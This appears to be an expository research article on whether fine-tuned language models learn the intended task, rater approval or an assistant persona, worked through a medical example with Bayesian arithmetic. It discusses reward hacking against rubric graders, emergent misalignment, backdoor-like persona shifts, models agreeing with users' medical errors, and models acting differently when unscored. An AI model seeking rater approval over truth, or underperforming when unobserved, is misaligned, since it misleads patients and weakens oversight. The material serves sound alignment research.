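# Intended task, rater approval or assistant persona: which explanation of its training data does a language model learn?

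## Three explanations that fit the same training data

To turn a language model into an assistant, developers collect examples of good answers and train the model to produce answers like them. More than one explanation usually fits the examples. A model that answers medical questions well in training may have learned to do medicine well, to write what its raters approve of, or to act as a certain kind of character, such as a careful doctor. All three produce the same answers to the training questions but different answers to some others, so it matters which one the model learned once people use it for things the training set didn't cover. Researchers call inputs like the training data in-distribution and unfamiliar inputs off-distribution.

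### How developers make an assistant

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In pretraining, developers adjust the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, so that it gives high probability to the token that actually comes next in a huge collection of web pages, books and code. The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which continues "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name and then a long run of unrelated web text.

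Next, in supervised fine-tuning, developers keep the next-token objective but train the model on a much smaller set of conversations between a user and an assistant. They usually compute the loss only on the assistant's tokens, so the model learns to write answers rather than users' questions. After this and further training, a model answers the question about 2006 in two sentences and stops.

For many qualities it is easier to recognize a good answer than to write one, and here developers use reinforcement learning from ratings. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a person or program scores them, and an algorithm shifts the parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. People cannot score millions of answers, so developers often train a second network, a reward model, to predict human judgments. Raters compare pairs of answers to a prompt $x$. If $r(x,y)$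 is the reward model's score for answer $y$, the standard recipe sets the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and fits $r$ so that the raters' actual choices come out as probable as possible. Some developers skip the human comparisons and have another language model check each answer against a written list of criteria, a rubric. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", since what the developer wants is good answers and what the algorithm gets is a score.

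A system prompt is text, normally hidden from the user, that the developer places before the conversation. It supplies context, such as the date, or instructions, such as to talk like a pirate. It changes the model's behavior without changing any parameters.

### The running example

Suppose a developer takes a base model and fine-tunes it on medical questions from the public, each with an answer that raters scored highly. One of the questions might be one that Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took from a telemedicine site. A parent has a three-month-old with a cough, no fever and a good appetite, and wants to know when to worry. The doctor on the site replied that a baby who feeds vigorously and stays active is probably fine, and that trouble with feeding or breathing calls for an examination soon. Suppose also that the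 raters made no mistakes on this training set, so that every answer they scored highly is good medicine too. (Real training sets are not this clean.)

An explanation of these answers is a rule or disposition that would produce them and that also settles what to do on new inputs.

- On the *intended task* explanation, the model does what the developer meant the examples to teach, which is to answer patients' medical questions accurately and usefully.
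- On the *rater approval* explanation, the model produces whatever the person or program scoring it would score highly.
- On the *assistant persona* explanation, the model acts as a character whose traits account for the answers. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, develop this idea into a general account of AI assistants.

The three explanations describe patterns in a model's answers. A model fits the rater approval explanation if it gives the answers raters would like, whether or not anything inside the network represents a rater.

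The persona explanation has many versions, because many characters would write the same medical answers. One is a knowledgeable, careful and honest adviser. Another is a people-pleaser who knows medicine, whose answers would be hard to tell from those of a model that learned to seek rater approval. The table below assumes the honest adviser.

### Four new prompts

| New prompt | Intended task | Rater approval | Assistant persona |
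|---|---|---|---|
| "I've had crushing chest pain for twenty minutes and my left arm is numb. Should I sleep it off?" | Call an ambulance | Call an ambulance | Call an ambulance |
| "I have the flu. Which antibiotic clears it fastest?" (The rater also believes that antibiotics treat flu.) | None, because flu is a virus | Names an antibiotic | None, because flu is a virus |
| A system prompt states that no one will read or score the reply. The user wants twelve medicines checked for interactions. | Checks all 66 pairs | Depends on whether an actual score is needed | Checks all 66 pairs |
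| "The cashier gave me fifty dollars too much in change. Do I have to tell her?" | Settles nothing | Whatever raters of such replies like | Yes, give it back |

The three explanations predict the same answer to the chest pain question because a lay rater knows as well as a doctor what to do about it. They predict different answers to the flu question because the rater shares the patient's mistaken belief that antibiotics work against flu. That belief is common. A review of studies in high-income countries, *Public knowledge, beliefs and behaviours related to antimicrobial resistance and antibiotics*, found that on average 52% of respondents thought antibiotics work against viruses and 44% thought they work against colds or flu, though individual studies ranged from 13% to 86% on colds and flu. Raters with some medical training are less likely to make the mistake, but many still do. *Global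 and regional knowledge of antibiotic use and resistance among healthcare students* pools many surveys and estimates that 70% of these students know antibiotics don't work against viruses. A developer who recruits nursing or pharmacy students to score answers should therefore expect roughly three in ten of them to share the flu patient's error.

Existing assistants sometimes go along with a user's mistake. *When helpfulness backfires* describes models that complied with illogical requests for medical information and produced false statements, even though they had the correct information. This behavior is evidence against the intended task and the honest adviser, but it does not distinguish rater approval from the people-pleasing character.

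For the unscored request, the prediction depends on the word "would" in the definition of rater approval. If the model produces what a rater *would* score highly, it checks all 66 pairs as usual, since a rater would like that. If its behavior depends on an actual score, a thorough answer earns no more than a lazy one. A model could learn the second version only if it can tell scored situations from unscored ones. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* describes how a model might learn cues that distinguish training from deployment, after which training changes which of its existing policies it expresses in training without changing the policies themselves.

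The cashier question is not about medicine. The developer surely has a view about keeping other people's money, but did not write the medical examples to teach it, so the intended-task explanation makes no prediction here. The persona explanation predicts an honest answer, because a character who is honest about medicine would also be honest in a shop. It also implies that training on bad medical answers could make the model behave worse outside medicine, an effect that Marks and colleagues count as evidence for their account.

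### What "nested" means

The approval explanation covers every situation that the medicine explanation covers, and the character explanation covers all of those and more. But the three can give different answers in a situation they all cover.

Treat each explanation as a function $f$ that assigns answers to the inputs in some domain $D$. The intended task covers medical questions. Rater approval covers those and anything else that someone could score. The persona covers anything a character could face, scored or not. So, roughly,

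$$D_{\text{task}} \subset D_{\text{approval}} \subset D_{\text{persona}}.$$

"Nested" here refers only to this ordering of domains. The explanations themselves would be strict subsets of one another only if the wider one also gave the same answers as the narrower one wherever both apply, so that $f_{\text{approval}}(x)=f_{\text{task}}(x)$ for every medical question $x$. This equality fails on the flu question and on every other medical question that raters get wrong. The ordering of domains also requires defining approval by the scores raters would give. If only actual scores count, an unscored medical question is in the task's domain but not in approval's.

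In medicine, lay raters' approval often conflicts with the intended task. Shekar and colleagues had four physicians judge AI answers to 150 patient questions, and the physicians put 44% of the answers in a low-accuracy group. The researchers then showed lay participants a mix of low-accuracy AI answers, high-accuracy AI answers and doctors' answers. The participants rated the low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors', and did no better than about chance at identifying an answer's source. Newer models make fewer such errors than the AI in that study, but the finding about the raters may well still apply.

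Programs that score answers make their own errors. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared cheap and expensive grading models against a panel of three frontier models. On medical answers, the cheap grader, GPT-4o-mini, matched the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria, and when they disagreed, it had usually given credit that the panel refused. After the researchers began training a model against this grader, they checked the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit. All three panel members rejected 39% of these at the first check and 65% by the end. The panel also consists of language models, so its rejections are good evidence of error but not proof.

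Rater approval can diverge from the intended task even when every item on the rater's rubric is sensible. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a model whose reward was a weighted sum over a checklist of medical criteria. Under such a sum, a reminder to drink water can add as much to the reward as the decision to send someone to hospital, and it is much easier to get right. Training raised the model's checklist score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in verbiage. The same language model graded both measures, so the gap comes from the difference in criteria.

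In cases like these, the training data contain some evidence about which explanation is right, because bad answers that score highly fit rater approval but not the intended task. That evidence is omitted from the clean version of the running example to isolate the harder problem, in which all the explanations fit the data perfectly.

### Why low loss cannot choose among them

The usual measure of fit is the loss. For a model $p$ and a distribution of prompts and answers, it is the average

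$$L(p)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log p(y\mid x)\big],$$

which is low when the model gives high probability to the answers in the data. The formula involves the model's behavior only on prompts that the distribution contains. Anyone could rewrite its answers to every other prompt and $L$ would not move. So a model that has learned the intended task and a model that has learned rater approval can reach the same loss on the medical set, and then one tells the flu patient the truth while the other names an antibiotic. Testing on fresh questions from the same source does not help, because the two models agree on those as well.

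This hardly changes if such prompts are rare instead of absent. Suppose one training prompt in a million is a question like the flu one, and the two models' log-probabilities for the correct answer differ by 10. Their average losses then differ by $10 \times 10^{-6} = 0.00001$, which is too small to notice.

In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) study a toy case in which the training data are strings of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s. Every string obeys two rules: the letters balance, and no *a* comes after a *b*. The prompt *abaa* breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in the data and the loss doesn't constrain how a model continues it. A model might still balance the letters by adding *bb*. The researchers trained a small transformer, the standard architecture for language models, and it balanced the letters on 43.7% of such prompts. They then trained two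 more models with an extra push toward or away from balancing. All three models reached the same minimal test loss but balanced the letters at widely different rates. The researchers also prove that if one model can learn a task from examples in its prompt, another model can come arbitrarily close to it in fit and still fail to do so, provided the prompt is long enough.

The problem is older than chatbots. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) named it underspecification and found it in fields including medical imaging and clinical risk prediction, where one training procedure could return many predictors that did equally well on held-out data but behaved very differently in use. The philosopher Saul Kripke had made a similar point about people, using an imagined function "quus" that equals addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives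 5. Someone who has only added numbers below 57 has followed both rules. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies the puzzle to models that do arithmetic. They score almost perfectly on numbers of the lengths they trained on, but their accuracy collapses on longer ones. A model that had learned addition and was limited only by memory or precision should get worse gradually.

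Recent experiments suggest that when the loss does not determine which explanation a model learns, the model's state after pretraining does. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small models on statements about the positions of cities. The models differed only in their random seeds, and their final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to compute angles between cities, using cities all from the Americas or all from the rest of the world, and tested it on questions that mixed the two groups. Accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Accuracy on unmixed questions did little to predict this, since the median model scored 0.89 and models that failed on mixed questions fitted the training task as well as those that did better. Changing the fine-tuning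 seed mattered much less than changing the pretraining seed, except for models near the borderline.

The failures in that toy world are failures of skill. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, study something closer to the choice between rater approval and the intended task. They gave checkpoints of the open model OLMo3 (saved stages of one pretraining run) a list of claims labeled true or false, such as the obviously false "The Renaissance began in Japan". The labels fit two rules, one about what is true and one about what sounds true. They then tested the model on claims where the two rules give different answers, such as the true but implausible claim that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. As pretraining went on, the model switched back and forth between the rules, although its loss and its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed steady.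 The researchers also fine-tuned different checkpoints on the same insecure computer code. Some became more inclined to make harmful choices on unrelated questions, and others became slightly less inclined to.

So models that look alike by every ordinary measure can learn different things from the same examples. Reizinger and colleagues compare the tendencies that cause these differences to a prior, the set of probabilities a learner has before seeing the data. Bayes' rule is the formula for combining a prior with data.

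## Fine-tuning as updating a prior, with the arithmetic

Bayes' rule multiplies an explanation's prior probability by the probability that the explanation gives to the data, then rescales so that the probabilities of all the explanations add up to one. When there are only two explanations to compare, $A$ and $B$, the rescaling cancels out. If the training set has prompts $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and answers $y_1,\dots,y_n$, taking logarithms gives

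$$\log_2\frac{P(A\mid \text{data})}{P(B\mid \text{data})}=\log_2\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2\frac{p(y_i\mid x_i,A)}{p(y_i\mid x_i,B)}.$$

The left side is the log-odds of $A$ against $B$ after training, and the first term on the right is the log-odds before training. Each term in the sum is the evidence from one example. It compares the two explanations' likelihoods, which are the probabilities they give to that answer for that prompt. The logarithms are base 2, so every term is in bits. One bit of evidence doubles the odds, and ten bits multiply them by 1,024.

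Suppose a pretrained model assigns 8:1 odds that a careful doctor, rather than a quack, wrote the answers on a health site. This gives the doctor a 3-bit lead. If a quack is four times as likely as a doctor to write a certain kind of bad answer, each one shifts the odds 2 bits toward the quack. After two, the odds are 2:1 in favor of the quack.

The same answer can be strong evidence about a model's character after one prompt and little evidence after another. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes how researchers fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. Broad bad behavior that results from training on narrow bad examples is called emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material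 for a security course. Marks and colleagues explain such results by asking what sort of character would give each training answer to its prompt. A malicious programmer is much more likely than a helpful one to slip a flaw into code that someone plans to use. Both would write flawed code for a teacher who asked for it, so the likelihood ratio in that case is close to 1 and the log-odds hardly change.

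### Scores as evidence

In reinforcement learning, the model gets scores instead of example answers. A score is not a probability, but Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) showed how to treat it as evidence in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*.

They start from a problem with maximizing the score alone. The best model by that standard puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer, and in practice models trained this way lose fluency and variety. Developers therefore often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model $p_0$. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

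$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\ln\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}\right],$$

which is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. For a single prompt $x$, training then tries to maximize

$$J(p)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_0),$$

where $r$ is the score and $\beta$ sets the price of departing from $p_0$.

To find the best $p$, define a new distribution

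$$p^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,p_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

in which $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{p^*(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x)$. Putting this into $J$ makes the $p_0$ terms cancel and leaves

$$J(p)=\beta\ln Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $p$. The second is never positive and is zero only when $p=p^*$, so the optimum is $p^*$, which is proportional to $p_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this short proof and notes that the result was already known in research on "control as inference", which treats choosing actions as a probability problem.

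Korbak and colleagues treat $p_0$ as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence. To make this literal, they introduce a yes-or-no event, roughly that the text is as good as it should be, and let $e^{r/\beta}$ be the probability of that event given the text. This requires scores of zero or below, which a developer can get by subtracting a constant. The optimal model then writes what the starting model would have written, conditional on the text being good by the score's standard.

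For two possible answers the result becomes another sum of log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{p^*(y_1\mid x)}{p^*(y_2\mid x)}=\ln\frac{p_0(y_1\mid x)}{p_0(y_2\mid x)}+\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}.$$

In the standard recipe for reward models, the difference $r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$ is the log-odds that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. Suppose the starting model is nine times as likely to tell the flu patient that no antibiotic helps as to name one, and that raters prefer the answer with the antibiotic three times out of four, or at odds of 3 to 1. With $\beta=1$, the optimal model still gives the correct answer three times as often as the wrong one. With the same raters but $\beta=0.1$, their log-odds are multiplied by ten, so the evidence for the antibiotic becomes $3^{10}=59{,}049$ to 1, and the optimal model names one at odds of 6,561 to 1.

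*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also contrasts a modest update under a strong penalty with one that treats the score as something like absolute truth. It adds that in practice an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a given distance. A developer who omits the penalty but stops early may therefore get a similar compromise between prior and score.

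The derivation describes the optimum, which real training may not reach, and Korbak and colleagues list regularities that their account does not explain. For example, the average score during training rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. A more serious gap for the choice among explanations is that the objective, like the loss, covers only training prompts, so it does not determine the answer to the cashier question. The formula's prior is over answers to one prompt, but predicting answers to other prompts requires a prior over explanations.

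The same reading extends to explanations. If each explanation $h$ gives its own distribution over answers, and every training answer is good in the sense above, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(h\mid \text{all good})\;\propto\;P(h)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x_i,h)}\big[e^{r(x_i,y)/\beta}\big].$$

An explanation gains weight when its answers score well, and the change affects the model's answers to every prompt the explanation covers. The KL result doesn't prove that networks update this way.

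### The size principle

Psychologists encountered the problem of nested explanations when studying how children learn words. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) describes a learner who hears someone call a Dalmatian named Max a "fep". The word could mean Dalmatian, dog or animal, among other things. The learner then sees three more feps, all Dalmatians. All three meanings still fit, but "Dalmatian" now seems a much better guess than "dog", because if the word meant dog, it would be a suspicious coincidence that four random feps were all of one breed.

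Xu and Tenenbaum model this by assuming that the examples are random draws from the things the word covers. If a hypothesis $h$ covers $\text{size}(h)$ things, each draw has probability $1/\text{size}(h)$, and $n$ draws have probability

$$p(\text{examples}\mid h)=\left(\frac{1}{\text{size}(h)}\right)^{n}$$

as long as $h$ covers them all, and zero otherwise. They call this the size principle. Suppose the narrow concept covers 10 things and the broad one 100. Each example favors the narrow concept by 10 to 1, so three examples favor it by 1,000 to 1, or about 10 bits.

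The prior still matters. Suppose a learner expects new words to name kinds like "dog" 50 times as often as breeds. After one Dalmatian, "dog" is still favored by 5 to 1. After two, "Dalmatian" is favored by 2 to 1, and after three by 20 to 1. Xu and Tenenbaum also point out that a learner needs a prior that favors some sets of objects over others. If every possible set were equally probable at the start, the size principle would always favor the set containing only the examples seen so far, and the learner would never apply a word to anything new.

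The size principle depends on where the examples come from. Lewis and Frank, in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, distinguish strong sampling, in which someone picks examples from the concept itself, from weak sampling, in which someone picks objects without regard to the concept and then learns whether they belong. Under weak sampling, picking a Dalmatian is equally likely under both hypotheses, so the narrow concept gets no bonus. Xu and Tenenbaum had found that learners who saw three examples chosen by a knowledgeable teacher generalized more narrowly than learners who had picked the same kinds of examples themselves. The study had only 14 adults, and its estimate of the effect, 1.49 standard deviations, had an uncertainty range from 0.01 to 2.97. Lewis and Frank repeated the experiment five times. Their combined results confirm that people are sensitive to the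 source of the examples, but the effect is smaller than Xu and Tenenbaum's estimate. In the first of the five, with 195 people, it was 0.17 standard deviations and not statistically significant.

### Why the bonus is absent from fine-tuning

The probability that an explanation gives to a whole training example has two factors:

$$p(x,y\mid h)=p(x\mid h)\;p(y\mid x,h).$$

The size bonus comes from the first factor, the probability that this prompt would turn up. The fine-tuning loss usually leaves out the prompts, so it measures only the second factor. In Lewis and Frank's terms, this is weak sampling, because the developer chooses the prompts and the model learns what to answer.

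All the training prompts in the running example are medical. Suppose the honest adviser covers ten times as many kinds of prompt as the intended task. If fine-tuning scored the prompts as draws from an explanation's domain, 1,000 medical prompts would favor the intended task by more than 3,300 bits. When fine-tuning scores only the answers, the prompts favor neither explanation. The absence of questions about cashiers doesn't count against the adviser explanation, because the developer picked the questions. All three explanations predict the same answers, so every term in the evidence sum is $\log_2 1=0$, and the odds after training equal the odds before it, however many examples the developer used.

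A learner that ignores how its inputs arise behaves differently from one that models it. *Differential Use of Implicit Negative Evidence in Generative and Discriminative Language Learning* (Hsu and Griffiths, 2009) tested this with an invented language of four verbs and three sentence structures. One verb appeared 18 times in the first structure, marked grammatical, and 6 times in the third, marked ungrammatical, but never in the second. A statistical model that learned which grammatical sentences occur, and how often, rejected that verb in the second structure. A model that learned only to label given sentences accepted it, because the structure had worked with other verbs and the model did not treat the verb's absence as evidence. The researchers found the same split among 22 people when they presented identical sentences in two ways. People who heard the sentences from an adult who always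 spoke correctly and a child who never did tended to reject the missing combination. People who judged each sentence and received feedback, a task that fine-tuning on answers resembles, tended to accept it.

Newer work on image and text classifiers points to the same conclusion. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) compares networks that learn what inputs look like given their label with the usual classifiers, which learn the label given the input. The usual classifiers rely more on shortcuts, features that predict the label in training but not elsewhere. The shortcut works on most training examples, and the training signal from those examples fades quickly. Making the network larger did not help.

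In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which it named bird species by names current in the 19th century. The model then acted in other conversations as though it lived in that century, and would say that the United States has 38 states. The training answers are far more probable from a 19th-century speaker than from a modern assistant, but they are equally probable from a modern assistant that switches to the 19th century only when someone asks about birds. Since both explanations fit the data equally well, Betley and colleagues conclude that something like a prior must have favored the broader one, the 19th-century speaker. They suggest a penalty on complexity, a word with several senses for a neural network. The penalty might fall on the narrow explanation, they add, because pretraining text contains many 19th-century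 speakers and no one who becomes one only on the subject of birds.

The bonus might return when the examples are in the prompt instead of the training set, because pretraining teaches a model to predict every token, including those in the questions. Berczi, Kim and colleagues put up to 90 of the old bird names into the prompts of models they had not fine-tuned, and saw essentially no change of persona. They think this is because bird names do not point to a character that pretraining represents strongly. Another possible reason, based on the size principle, is that ninety questions in a row about birds are much more likely in a list of bird names than in a general conversation with a Victorian. But harmless biographical facts about Hitler did produce a Hitler persona in the same setting, even though those questions were nearly as narrow, which somewhat favors Berczi and colleagues' explanation.

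### When raters make mistakes

The explanations tie only because the raters in the running example made no mistakes. Suppose instead that they got 20 of 1,000 questions wrong because they gave the high score to an answer that named an antibiotic whenever a patient with a virus asked for one. For simplicity, assume each question has one good answer and one bad one. The training set then has 980 good answers and 20 bad ones.

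An intended-task explanation with no room for error gives the bad answers a probability of zero, and a single one would eliminate it. The fair competitor is "intended task plus 2% noise", which gives the good answer to every question a probability of 0.98 and the bad answer 0.02. A bad answer then costs $-\log_2 0.02\approx 5.64$ bits and a good one $-\log_2 0.98\approx 0.029$ bits, so the total is

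$$20\times 5.64+980\times 0.029\approx 113+29\approx 141\text{ bits}.$$

Rater approval predicts all 1,000 answers with certainty and pays nothing. It gains 141 bits, which multiplies its odds by more than $10^{42}$.

This evidence has to outweigh rater approval's lower prior probability, which is lower because the explanation must include an account of which mistakes raters make. A common convention makes an explanation's prior probability $2^{k}$ times smaller if it takes $k$ more bits to describe. Under that convention, rater approval ends up more probable if describing the raters' errors takes fewer than 141 bits. Good language models can compress English to about one bit per character, so 141 bits is enough for a sentence or two, and "antibiotics cure viral infections" is shorter than that. The number of bits needed inside a network may differ from the length of an English sentence.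 The same kind of complexity matters in the debate over whether a model becomes a "direct translator" that reports what it has learned or a "human simulator" that reports what a person would believe.

If the errors are unpredictable, the gain disappears. When raters misread 20 questions at random, nothing predicts which ones, so rater approval too must give every good answer 0.98 and every bad one 0.02, and the explanations tie again. In an intermediate case, raters go wrong on one in five of 100 recognizable questions and never on the other 900. Rater approval then loses about 72 bits to uncertainty about those 100, so it gains 69 bits instead of 141.

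Real ratings vary a lot in ways that raters' shared beliefs would not predict. Korbak and colleagues quote agreement rates between annotators of 68% and 72% in two well-known projects, and between annotators and researchers of 77% and 63%. Many of those disagreements must be about taste, where both answers are acceptable, so they do not measure medical error. They do suggest that a developer cannot work out the advantage of the rater-approval explanation from the error rate alone. That advantage depends on how much of the error raters share, and the belief that antibiotics treat flu is widely shared.

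The gain also grows with the size of the training set. With 10,000 examples and the same kind of error, it is about 1,414 bits, while the error takes no more bits to describe than before. If careful checking cuts the error rate from 2% to 0.2%, the gain falls to about 21 bits per 1,000 examples. That is a large improvement, but a large enough training set would still offset it.

Every explanation that predicts the mistakes gains the 141 bits, not just rater approval. A sincere adviser who wrongly believes that antibiotics treat viruses predicts them equally well, and so does the intended task with a single false belief added. Models that learned these explanations would all give the flu patient the same bad answer. Their answers would differ on the unscored request for a drug check, or on some other topic where raters are wrong. Systematic errors count against the intended task, but they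 don't favor rater approval over a misinformed persona, so the choice between those two depends on the prior.

### Where the arithmetic is only approximate

Gradient descent, the algorithm that trains the network, adjusts the parameters in small steps that lower the loss. It does not keep a list of explanations and their probabilities. Betley and colleagues describe networks as doing "a very approximate form of Bayesian inference", and experiments give some idea of how approximate it is.

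The most precise test used examples in a prompt rather than fine-tuning. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave small open models up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers by a character such as a psychopath, then measured how often the models answered the next question in character. They fitted a log-odds formula with a prior term and an evidence term, and its predictions for Llama 3.1 8B correlated with the model's behavior on held-out data at 0.98. Under Bayes' rule, the evidence from independent examples should grow in proportion to their number $N$, but in the best fit it grew as $N^{1-\alpha}$ for some positive $\alpha$, so later examples counted for less. If $\alpha$ were one half, 100 examples would carry the weight of ten. If evidence grew this way in fine-tuning too, the 141 bits would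 shrink considerably.

Berczi and colleagues add a third term to the formula to account for fine-tuning. In their prompt experiments with Llama 3.3 70B, about six facts about Hitler were enough for the model to identify as him half the time. They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 such facts for up to five passes, then tried to undo the effect by putting ordinary assistant answers in the prompt. These answers restored 68% of the lost alignment (a score for acceptable answers to unrelated questions) after two passes, but only 14% after five. An ideal Bayesian would learn nothing from rereading the same 90 facts, but gradient descent keeps changing the model's weights. Small doses of the ordinary answers even made the early versions of the model identify as Hitler more often. Berczi and colleagues suspect that the question-and-answer format itself cued what the model had learned in fine-tuning before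 the content could have an effect.

Fine-tuning also gives new examples far more weight than old ones. Before it was fine-tuned on the 208 bird-name examples, GPT-4.1 had already been trained extensively as a modern assistant. A learner that counted old and new examples equally would prefer the narrow explanation, old names for birds and modern answers otherwise, because the 19th-century persona contradicts nearly everything the model learned before. GPT-4.1 learned the broad persona because the fine-tuning loss no longer included the old examples. Developers can add such examples back to the training data. When Betley and colleagues marked their Hitler examples with distinctive formatting and made ordinary assistant answers 97% of the training set, the model acted like Hitler when the formatting appeared and like an assistant when it did not. A persona that ignores the formatting does not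 fit data that contains both kinds of example.

The model also need not settle on one explanation. It can hold a mixture,

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_h w_h(x)\,p(y\mid x,h),$$

in which the weights $w_h(x)$ add up to one and may depend on the prompt. *R$^2$A* (2026) writes a model's behavior in this form, with personas as the explanations, and calls the two factors persona selection and persona realization. The formula describes behavior and does not require separate parts of the network for the two. An earlier version of the idea concerned truthfulness. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes work by Joshi and colleagues in which fine-tuning a model on one set of facts could make it more truthful about unrelated facts, as if the training had raised the weight of a truthful persona.

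Emergent misalignment also looks like a mixture. The model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to eight selected questions 20% of the time and to a wider set of 48 questions 6% of the time. A single, thoroughly malicious character would presumably give them more often, although one that hides its malice or is only sometimes malicious would also fit. Exact Bayesian updating can leave a mixture even after 6,000 examples, because "malicious in general" and "writes insecure code and is otherwise ordinary" make the same predictions about the training set, so their relative probabilities stay as they were in the prior. If one explanation's predictions were worse by just a hundredth of a bit per example, it would be 60 bits behind after 6,000 examples and have almost no probability left.

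*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* gives direct evidence that fine-tuning changes the weight of something the model already had. It reports a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that is present before the harmful fine-tuning. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model without the harmful training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. The researchers took the directions from a model that had already learned to follow instructions, so this experiment alone does not show that they came from pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that some similar directions extracted early in pretraining still steered the same traits in the finished assistant.

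Fine-tuning may do more than change the weights of the mixture. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona account does not predict how coherent the new persona will be, or whether it explains all of the model's behavior. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to represent characters and keep them apart. The study compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with models fine-tuned on secure code, using models from four families that answered a questionnaire about moral values while playing various personas. If the proposal is right, fine-tuning alters the $p(y\mid x,h)$ in the mixture as well as the weights, and Bayes' rule over a fixed list of characters describes only part of the change.

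## The case that the model learns the intended task

If all three explanations fit the training answers equally well, fine-tuning on those answers doesn't change their relative odds, so the case for the intended task rests mostly on the prior from pretraining. Pretraining text includes a vast amount of medical writing, much of it by people who were trying to be accurate. A model that predicts this text well has probably learned what separates a correct answer from a merely popular one, and fine-tuning then only has to select a concept the model already has. The prompt often helps by naming the task, and some developers also train on documents that describe how they want the model to behave.

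### What a pretrained model can label without help

If a model already has a concept, it should be able to sort examples by it before anyone supplies labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested this with a method that starts from a handful of random labels, then adds and revises labels to make

$$\sum_i \log P(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labeled examples})$$

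as large as possible. The sum is large when the model can predict each label from the rest, which tends to happen when the labels all follow one concept that the model finds natural. The researchers also imposed simple rules of logic, such as that two different answers to a question can't both be true. Then they fine-tuned the model on its own labels.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Llama 3 70B did about as well after training on its own labels as after training on the correct ones. This result is the most informative for choosing among the explanations, because a language model also has a good grasp of what people would say, and labeling by that concept would have produced a coherent set of wrong labels. The search mostly found the true labels instead. The prompt probably helped, since it asked whether each claim was true or false.

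The method also beat training on crowdsourced judgments of which chatbot reply was more helpful and harmless. This result is weaker evidence that the model learned the intended task. The researchers took the majority vote of four raters as the right answer, so a model that had learned what most raters approve of would have scored just as well.

The method failed when the developer's intention was arbitrary. In one test, the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and the model did no better than chance because its concept of a good poem doesn't include mentioning the sun. In medicine, pretraining supplies the concept of a true answer, but a clinic's own rule about when to refer a patient is closer to the arbitrary rule about the sun. The argument from the prior therefore applies only to the part of the developer's intention that other people have written about.

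Raters' mistakes threaten this argument, but some of them may do little harm. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) prove for a simple class of learners that a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the others. In two of their cases, the supervisors' average squared error is 5, but the student's error is 3 when the largest errors lie in a direction it can't represent and 6 when they lie in a direction it can. A capable model should likewise treat scattered misreadings as noise, but it can easily represent raters' shared belief that antibiotics cure flu. Errors of that kind give rater approval its 141-bit advantage.

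### The direct translator and the human simulator

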